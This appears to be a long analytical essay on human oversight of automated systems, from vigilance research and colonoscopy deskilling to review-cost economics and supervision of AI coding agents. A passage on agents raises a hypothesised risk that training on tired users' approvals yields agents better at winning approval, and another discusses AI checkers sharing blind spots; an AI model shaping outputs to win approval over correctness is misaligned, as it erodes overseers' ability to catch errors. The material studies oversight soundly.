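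People can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, so the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The plant probably installed the computer because it made decisions faster and better than the operator. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor therefore "has been given an impossible task," since the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

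The argument is strongest for processes that can't simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is easy and cheap. The baker's loan can wait until Monday, so a loan officer never has to take over in seconds but still has to stay alert and recognise a bad loan. For operators who do have to take over, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, which airline crews also use. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

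Bainbridge's account combines several processes that psychologists mostly study separately. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Attention fades

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of a radar operator's job. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed roughly 15 percent of these in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent after that.

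*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Psychologists have found similar declines many times but still disagree about what causes them. Watchers may get worse at telling a double step from a single one, or they may want to be surer before reporting a double step. They may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other explanations because someone who isn't looking reports neither real signals nor false ones.

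Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work as evidence that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". That is too strong, since Mackworth's subjects still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours, which is mediocre but not useless. But his double steps came every few minutes, and a good automatic system may go months without a serious fault.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

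The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the bags did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss targets when the targets are rare, and real targets can be much rarer than those in Wolfe's task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 per 100,000.

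In 1,000 bags, Wolfe's percentages mean 35 missed targets out of 500 in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second. If people check a machine's answers the way they checked the bags, fewer errors will get through when the machine makes fewer, even though people miss a larger share of them. But the person also contributes less. When a machine is right 99 percent of the time, a person who catches 70 percent of its errors does more harm than good if they also change more than about 0.7 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

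People who rarely find anything may get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of trials and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering instead. If they are right, rarity causes many misses by letting attention lapse, and the problems of rarity and inattention overlap more than the separate research on each suggests.

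### People accept the answer they get

Mackworth's watchers had to notice the signal themselves. Many machines now supply an answer, and people may accept it without looking at the evidence in front of them. Psychologists call this *automation bias*.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to fly a simulated flight and respond to events shown on their instruments. Some students also had a computer that monitored the instruments and told them what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Inattention could explain the missed events, but the students also often followed the computer's advice when the instruments in front of them contradicted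 it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people become complacent about a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This suggests that some of the behaviour is sensible. If a check finds an error once in 1,000 times, a busy person is wrong to skip it only if missing that error is worse than doing 1,000 checks. But people who skip checks rarely know how often they would find an error or how bad it would be.

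Automation bias isn't universal. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI program gave its evidence too little weight. They may not yet have become complacent because they were new to the program, or they may have trusted their own training more than the students trusted theirs.

### Unused skill may fade

The most widely discussed recent evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of the ability to do a task because a machine now does it, comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced such software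 in late 2021. Once the centres had the software, they switched it on for some days and off for others.

Before the doctors began using the AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

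However, nobody randomly assigned patients to the "before" and "after" periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of their early success had been luck (regression to the mean).

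Another result makes deskilling a less convincing explanation. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without AI a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because using it had made doctors worse on the days without it. But the patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much for unrelated reasons in so short a time, but the same argument applies to deskilling. If AI did cause the fall in detection, it may have made the doctors less attentive on days without it, rather than less able.

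Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted polyps of at least five millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

| Study | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
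|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

In Norway, detection without AI was almost the same at the end as at the beginning. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think that any deskilling may wear off. Seven of their doctors were relatively inexperienced and might have improved over two years without AI, hiding some loss of skill. But the six experienced doctors' detection rate also changed little, from 28.3 to 27.2 percent. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms.

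The colonoscopy evidence therefore justifies further measurement, but it doesn't yet give us good reason to believe that a few months of using AI makes experienced doctors forget how to find polyps. Bainbridge was concerned with people who might not practise for years, and none of these studies tested the effect of such a long gap.

### Overseeing an agent

AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal without approval for each one, combine all of these problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer."

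They argue that an agent can produce plans, reasoning, actions and results faster than anybody can read them. It also asks for permission repeatedly, and users, especially those of coding agents, tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely. Users then look for shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Meanwhile they do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

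Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's factories did not have. Developers often train AI models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that are better at getting their approval. Poor oversight would then help make the machine harder to oversee. This seems plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not demonstrate it in a working system.

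Much of the evidence that *oversight* does the damage is also indirect, because it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised it. A reviewer who works through an agent's code line by line may learn a lot. The more defensible claim is that current agents give people little reason to review that way.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to keep track of a series of actions as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The first argument applies less well when the agent works on a copy of the files and the user can inspect the result before anything takes effect.

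They propose a long list of remedies, including:

- **Deliberate friction.** The overseer writes down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving a risky step.
- **Rotation.** People move between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, and take enforced breaks.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying work unaided.
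- **Planted errors.** The organisation inserts known mistakes into the agent's output. If the overseer misses them, it can order a break or retraining.

### Do the remedies work?

The paper doesn't test any of these, but older research is relevant to several. The best evidence is for breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. Telling people how they were doing could also help to the same degree, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and slower reactions.

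Planting errors has a mixed record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was an occasional burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen the images. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Even if planted errors don't make an overseer more attentive, they can measure whether the overseer is paying attention, and few organisations now have a way to do that.

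Incentives may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when some targets carried a higher reward than others, although a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

Rotation between assisted and unassisted work is harder to judge. The Polish doctors were in effect already rotating, because the software was on some days and off others, and that study found a decline. The Japanese hospital also had examinations with and without AI side by side, and the study there found no decline. Neither study was designed to test rotation, so they show little more than that regular unaided work doesn't guarantee that performance won't decline.

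Friction has an obvious drawback. Bainbridge described an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A company that adds friction may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

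### Google's commuters

In the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in 2016, lent modified Lexus cars to employees for their commutes. The company describes the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the system. They had signed a promise to pay full attention and knew cameras were recording them.

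They enjoyed it, and one woman found that she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they soon stopped paying attention. One man turned around to search the back seat for his laptop, because he wanted to charge his phone, while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), a report on a press event at which Waymo showed some of the videos, adds that other people put on makeup and one fell asleep. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that the company changed course a couple of days after the nap. (The news report dates the filmed tests to 2013.)

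Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It noted a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. In that time a car on a freeway travels more than a quarter of a mile, and a driver who has just looked up may still not understand the traffic well enough to do the right thing. Google decided to build a car that would never need a driver to take over. It suspected that keeping a bored person attentive was "probably just as hard" as getting a car to drive itself.

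Google published no figures on how many volunteers misbehaved or how often, and it had another motive, serving people who can't drive. So this is better evidence of why Google changed its mind than of how drivers in general behave.

Other carmakers faced the same problem and kept the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, studied the results in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. If a sensor in the steering wheel did not detect their hands, the car displayed a reminder, then sounded increasingly insistent alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

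By the fourth week, the drivers were getting 26 percent more initial reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first, but 64 percent fewer of these escalated. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel, and around the time of the reminders they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more than before. The drop in escalations therefore did not mean they had become more careful, though a manufacturer could easily present it as proof that they had. Automation bias had little to do with this, since the drivers were making the small steering wheel movements that the car measured.

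Giving the driver something to do may work better than issuing reminders. Some cars let people make small steering adjustments without switching the system off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are survey answers, and careful people may prefer such cars, but the result fits the 1951 advice of Fitts and colleagues to give people an active role.

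The finding that people stop watching a reliable machine therefore supports two opposite responses. One is to help the supervisor stay alert, with breaks, active tasks and tests of attention. The other is to remove the supervisor and make the machine good enough to work alone. Which is right depends on how good the machine already is and whether it can fail safely without help. A car can often pull over, so removing its driver is at least feasible, but the car then has to handle every situation its designers once left to the driver. Bainbridge listed designers' mistakes as a major source of trouble in automated plants, and a car without a driver has nobody on board to correct them.

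## Why do organisations take people out of the loop?

Google gave up on human supervisors for its self-driving cars because its volunteers stopped watching the road. Most organisations, though, remove people because checking costs more than it saves. A firm can decide this even if it doesn't think its software is perfect.

### What a check is worth

Suppose software proposes actions and a person has to approve each one. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from one that gets through, and *c* the cost of a review, including any delay. A review prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays for itself when

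*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through costs the firm $2,000, then each review saves the firm $1.00 on average. If a review takes 30 seconds and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, each review costs $0.50, so the firm should keep the reviewer.

Then the software improves until only one action in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewer now rarely sees a harmful action and catches only 13.6 percent of them, a rate taken from research on coding agents. Each review still costs 50 cents, but it is now worth less than three cents.

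| Chance of harm | Share caught | Loss counted | Value of a review | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $2,000 | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $2,000 | $0.03 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $200,000 | $2.72 | $0.50 |

Either the fall in errors or the fall in the share the reviewer catches would have been enough to make the review cost more than it saves. The first tends to cause the second, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Better breaks and training would not make this review worth its cost, because at one harmful action in 10,000, even a reviewer who caught every one would save the firm an average of only 20 cents a review.

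The last row includes everyone's losses. If the harmful action is a leak of customers' records, the firm might lose $2,000 in refunds while its customers together lose $198,000. The check is worth $2.72 when all these losses are counted, which is enough to justify keeping it, but the firm drops it. The firm would keep the reviewer only if it had to bear at least about $37,000 of the loss.

In the model, firms can still have reason to check some actions. If all the harm comes from one action in a hundred, and the firm can tell in advance which ones those are, then one in 100 of those risky actions is harmful. Reviewing them is worth $2.72 each, even to a firm that counts only its own $2,000. A sensible firm would therefore send the risky actions to a person and let the rest through, much as mortgage lenders send exceptions to underwriters. How well this works depends on how accurately the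 firm can predict which actions are risky.

### Speed, competition and records

The inequality leaves out several things, including the good actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks. Most of them, if included, would weaken the case for keeping a person in the loop.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the review would take more than eight hours, which is a full-time job. The agent would also have to wait whenever the reviewer is away. That delay may cost much more than the reviewer's wages, especially when the action is a trade in a moving market or a response to a cyberattack.

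Competition makes it harder for a cautious firm to keep people in the loop. A firm that keeps a fifty-cent human check has to charge more or earn less than a rival that has dropped it. Some writers conclude that AI agents will generally outcompete tools that wait for people. Customers might pay extra for checked work, but they usually can't tell whether anyone checked it.

Each time an expert corrects the software, the firm also gets a record of what the expert would have done, which it can use to train the next version. At first this is a reason to keep the expert even when the review does not pay for itself. But if the training works, *p* falls and the expert's later reviews are worth less. Countrywide had done something similar by hand with its mortgage underwriters.

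### A race between two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it is not, because verification depends on human time and experience.

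In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the available computing power. Firms automate a task when this cost is less than a worker's wage. If they can profitably automate 30 percent of tasks today, doubling the computing power raises the share to 60 percent, and doubling it again makes every task profitable to automate.

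The cost of checking a task is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long an error takes to show itself, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) reports some mistakes in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to go wrong. A firm checks the work if this cost is below what it is willing to spend. The two costs divide all work into four groups:

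| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| **Expensive to automate** | Skilled human work that others can assess | Human work that nobody can easily assess |

More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, which moves them from the bottom row to the top, but it does not make the results cheaper to check. A growing share of work therefore ends up in the top right, where a firm can afford to produce the work but not to check it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to produce it unchecked when other people bear most of the loss. The firm in the last row of the first table, for example, bears 1 percent of it. They add that checking is partly a public good, because one firm's tools and lessons also help its competitors, which gives each firm even less reason to pay for it.

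They also think that automation will reduce the supply of people who can check. Junior employees become experts partly by doing routine work, so fewer will learn if machines do that work, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In the model, experience builds up through work and practice and fades at a constant rate. Halving both the routine work and the practice therefore eventually halves experience, which doubles the cost of checking.

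The "codifier's curse" concerns people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects a contract an AI model drafted, the correction becomes training data. The lawyer may see that this could help automate their work, but refusing would achieve little, because another lawyer with similar knowledge would take the money.

### What the model proves

These conclusions mostly follow from the assumptions, which is all a proof in a model can show. Computing power eventually makes every task cheap to automate because the equation lets the cost fall without limit. Checking remains scarce because the equation ties it to human experience. The missing junior loop also depends on assuming that people will do less routine work as machines do more, and that simulated practice won't make up the difference. Catalini and colleagues leave the codifier's curse out of the core model to keep the mathematics manageable.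 They show only that if reviewing produces useful records and those records make automation cheaper, then reviewing speeds up automation.

Some of the model's assumptions are open to doubt. Its formula for the cost of checking multiplies the reviewer's wage by the whole time an error stays hidden, almost as if the reviewer were paid to wait. The stated justification is that the reviewer remains responsible during that time. But mortgage lenders face the same delay, and they check their software against old loans instead of waiting. The core model also holds experts' wages fixed. In an extension where experts' pay rises faster than their skill, a more experienced reviewer makes checking more expensive, which reverses the relationship that the missing junior loop depends on.

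The observed evidence covers only parts of this account. The paper cites 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The falls were concentrated where people used AI mainly to automate work, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where it mainly assisted people. This fits the first half of the missing junior loop, but it can't show that firms will be short of competent reviewers in 2040, since those workers might learn elsewhere or the reviewers might need different skills. The paper also cites a more directly relevant study of robotic surgery, which covers only one profession but found that trainee surgeons had so little to do that they resorted to unofficial ways of learning.

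A firm that finds people too expensive could use a second AI model to check the first. Catalini and colleagues call this a false economy, because models with similar training may share blind spots. They assume a large penalty for this but don't measure it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring it in software by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. If a checker misses 30 percent of the first model's errors and 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3, and the check is worth much less than it appears. Ghanem cites research finding that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve.

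However, Ghanem also points out that a mathematical proof about a program, or a tool that applies fixed rules, does not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of error it covers. With such checks, the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of automating. Catalini and colleagues accept this for proofs and protein structures, which they class as easy to verify. How the two costs compare will therefore probably depend on the kind of work. The outlook seems worst where success is hard to define and failures are slow to appear, as in corporate strategy.

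### Machinists and their machines

Managers may remove people because those people have power, a possibility the cost model leaves out. The historian David Noble thought this happened to American machinists.

*Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) examines machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. A machinist traditionally guided the cutter with cranks and levers. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate this work. With *record-playback*, which General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms built in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape produced identical parts. With *numerical control*, a programmer in an office converted the engineering drawing into coded instructions, and the machine followed those instead of a machinist's example.

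Numerical control won out over record-playback, which GE never really marketed. The inventor John Parsons sold the idea of numerical control to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine three years later. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on the technology by 1959. It also paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory.

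Noble argued that managers disliked record-playback because it left the machinist in charge of how the part was made. One person who saw a demonstration said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who had worked on both systems explained that numerical control moved control of the machine to management, and saw no reason management shouldn't have it. Machinists had long used their control of the machines to limit how fast they worked. In 1946 they had led the biggest strike in GE's history, and GE's automation project began soon afterwards.

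These interviews are good evidence that some managers and engineers wanted control, but weaker evidence that this was why numerical control was chosen over record-playback. Noble himself gave other reasons. Record-playback could not make the most complicated aircraft parts, which required the cutter to move along four or five axes. Numerical control was also expected to save more on labour and on the special equipment that holds and guides each part. Noble emphasised control mainly because other accounts had left it out. He also objected to treating control as just another way of cutting costs, since a machine that produces more and a gun that intimidates a union might look the same on a balance sheet.

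It is slightly odd to count record-playback as favouring machinists, because it was an early case of a firm recording an expert's work. Once GE had recorded a machinist making a part, it could make that part again without the machinist. But machine tools mostly produce small batches, and somebody had to make the first of each new part, so the machinist's job was protected only as long as the parts kept changing.

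### The economists' reply

In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) give more weight to price. The machines developed for the Air Force were extremely precise and too expensive for most firms. Until the 1970s, they were used mainly by aircraft makers, many of which had government contracts that covered their costs and added a profit. In the late 1960s, Japanese firms designed cheaper machines without costly sensors. These weren't accurate enough for aircraft but suited other industries. Microprocessors then made the machines cheaper and more flexible, and they spread widely.

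The economists compared industries that relied on tools that switched to computer control early, such as lathes, with industries whose tools switched later. An industry with 10 percentage points more exposure to the switch, about the gap between aircraft and cars in 1990, had roughly 9 percent higher output per worker and 11 percent fewer production workers. Employment of college graduates rose. In the most exposed places, other industries and shops took on about as many men as metal manufacturing lost.

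This convincingly explains why the technology spread after 1970, but not why GE abandoned record-playback in the 1950s, when the Air Force was paying and cost mattered less. The evidence on unions also doesn't fit either side's account well. If managers had automated mainly to defeat organised workers, one might expect union members to have lost the most jobs, but nearly all the losses fell on workers outside unions. Boustan and colleagues suggest that unionised firms either adopted the machines more slowly or reduced their workforces more gradually. So workers' power did affect who lost work.

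Numerical control did not always take decisions away from machinists. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, president of a company specialising in the technology, wrote that small workshops used it with experienced machinists in charge, and that he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without one. He claimed that about 90 percent of the machines were in such workshops. The journalist James Fallows replied that, according to survey figures, 60 percent were in plants with more than 100 employees. He agreed that small shops were buying more as prices fell, and that Kuttner's description might become more typical.

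Historians also disagreed. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, recalls that Merritt Roe Smith admired the research behind Noble's later book on the subject but criticised its disregard for economic explanations. The two accounts can both be right about different decades. A buyer with a government subsidy could afford to choose a machine for the control it gave managers, but a small workshop in 1980 had to consider what it cost. The cost model could include control by counting a strike as part of *c*, but a model that counts every motive as a cost could be used to explain any decision after the fact.

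### Translators and their drafts

Translation is a better test of the cost explanation, because many translators are freelancers who could not stop production. The field also began with an unusually clear plan to augment translators.

In 1980 Martin Kay, a computational linguist at Xerox's PARC, wrote *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*. He proposed a "translator's amanuensis" that would start as little more than a word processor, showing the original text and the translation in separate parts of the screen. Later it would look up words and find similar passages the translator had already dealt with. Eventually it might attempt translations itself and prompt the translator for help with uncertain cases. Machines would take over functions "almost imperceptibly", and only those they could perform reliably.

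Kay contrasted this with a scheme he attributed to an American government office, in which a computer garbled a text and people then repaired it with coloured pencils. The office had automated the hardest and least understood step first and given its staff almost no tools for the rest.

Software companies built much of what Kay wanted. By the 1990s translators could buy *translation memory* programs that store old translations and suggest them when a similar sentence comes up. But after neural networks greatly improved machine translation around 2016, agencies increasingly had a machine draft the whole text and hired a translator to correct it. This is called *post-editing*, and it usually pays less per word. Kay made fun of this arrangement, but the drafts are much better now. The translator no longer chooses how to approach a sentence and only decides whether the machine's version is good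 enough.

The next step is to publish the machine's draft unedited. Suppose a post-editor charges $50 to correct a 1,000-word text. Editing is worth the price only if it prevents more than $50 of expected losses. It easily does for a contract or the instructions for a medicine, but probably not for a hotel review. Like the Fitts list, Kay's plan leads toward taking people out of the loop, because he did not say where his "little steps" should stop.

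Some unedited machine translation has replaced human translators, though much of it is work no one would have paid a person to do, such as translating a stranger's hotel review. In 2025 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more and less. They estimated that, without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023. The number of jobs still grew, but more slowly, and nearly all of that period came before chatbots that translate well. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 43 percent of translators said that generative AI had reduced their income, though people who had lost income may have been more likely to answer.

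Translators' recorded work has also helped to automate their profession. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers trained a translation program on the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which professionals had translated between English and French. Later systems learned from United Nations and European Union documents. These translators weren't checking a machine's work, so this isn't quite the codifier's curse. Post-editing comes closer, because each correction shows where the machine went wrong and what a professional would have written instead.

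### The Turing Trap

If firms remove people because it is cheaper, governments and research laboratories can influence how much firms save by doing so. Some economists think both have been wrongly increasing the saving.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the incentives to build AI that imitates people are too strong. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. A machine that does what workers already do can replace them, and they then lose bargaining power as well as wages. The gains could in principle be shared, but people whom the economy no longer needs would have little power to insist on that or otherwise change the arrangement, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap.

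Brynjolfsson thinks that augmentation usually creates more value. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things. (By "augmentation" Brynjolfsson means technology that makes people's work more valuable, which is not always the same as leaving them the decisions. A post-editor may produce more words an hour and decide less about each of them.)

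In "The Turing Trap", Erik Brynjolfsson blames three groups for favouring automation over augmentation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person's example proves that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job than to redesign the business, and wages are usually their largest expense. Governments tax work more heavily than equipment. If two companies each make a billion dollars with AI, and one employs a thousand people while the other employs nobody, the first company and its workers together pay far more tax.

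The tax argument draws on work by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. In 2020 they estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34 percent, but equipment and software at about 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. A firm might therefore replace a worker with a machine that is slightly worse value before tax. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that displace people without raising productivity much. Automated telephone menus are a familiar example.

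In 2023 Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson set out a programme for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that gives workers new skills and tasks, such as a tool that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. They proposed taxing labour and equipment more equally, publicly funding research into such tools, and building expertise within government to judge them. They also wanted to change what AI developers aim for.

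Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that the distinction between AI that augments people and AI that automates their work is clear in theory but can be trickier in practice, so he prefers broad changes to taxes and training over rules about particular technologies. The software that helped the loan officer and replaced the clerk would count as both. General-purpose models are even harder to classify, because the same model can help an electrician find a fault and, when connected to the right equipment, fix it without the electrician.

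It is also unclear whether firms that automate employ fewer people. Boustan and colleagues cite several studies in which firms that adopted robots grew and hired more workers, though another, from the Netherlands, found that workers were displaced. The firms that grew may have taken business from competitors, so their hiring doesn't show what happened to employment overall.

Taxes may matter less to oversight than to employment. If a third of the reviewer's 50-cent cost per check is tax, abolishing the tax would lower the cost to 33 cents, but the check would still be worth less than three cents to the firm with the improved software. Cheaper labour would save only checks whose value was already close to their cost. If the firm had to bear a fifth of the $200,000 loss, the same check would be worth 54 cents to it, and it would keep the reviewer even at the old cost of 50 cents.

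## How did coding assistants become autonomous agents?

In about five years, software developers have gone from accepting suggested lines of code to supervising AI agents that write whole programs. Developers were the first to use agents in large numbers, probably in part because a computer can test whether a program works. Engelbart started with programmers in 1962 partly for the same reason.

### From one line to a whole task

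In 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, previewed a coding assistant called Copilot, which it launched fully in June 2022. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, call this first generation of tools "autocomplete". Suppose a developer at the baker's bank has to fix a program that rounds loan repayments wrongly. The developer finds the faulty calculation and starts typing a correction. Copilot shows a possible ending in grey, which enters the program only if the developer presses a key to accept it.

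During 2024 and 2025, companies gave their assistants tools to search files, edit them and run commands. A developer could describe a bug in a sentence, and the agent would find the relevant code, propose a change, and ask permission to edit the file and then to run the tests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 with manual approval as the default. The developer still had to approve each of these steps, but the agent had already chosen where to look and what to change.

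From May 2025, developers could also hand over a whole task. OpenAI's Codex and a new GitHub agent worked on a copy of the code on a remote computer, then submitted a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the main program. The developer decided what to assign and whether to accept the result, but did not need to be involved in between.

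By 2026 some people were supervising several agents at once, or leaving them to run for hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

These generations overlap, since a developer who assigns whole tasks to an agent may still use autocomplete. But agents went from promising research tools to practical products in only about a year, according to *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

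### Users turned off the questions first

Many users themselves turned off Claude Code's default requirement that they approve its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used the tool fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times.

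However, experienced users also interrupted Claude more. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

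This is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of supervision. Anthropic later counted about ten actions per turn in a typical session, so an experienced user who interrupts 9 percent of turns interrupts roughly once every 110 actions. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrected Claude, and another 17 percent came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction regardless of how closely they watched. The two rates are averages across users, so they don't show that the people who approved everything automatically were the ones who interrupted.

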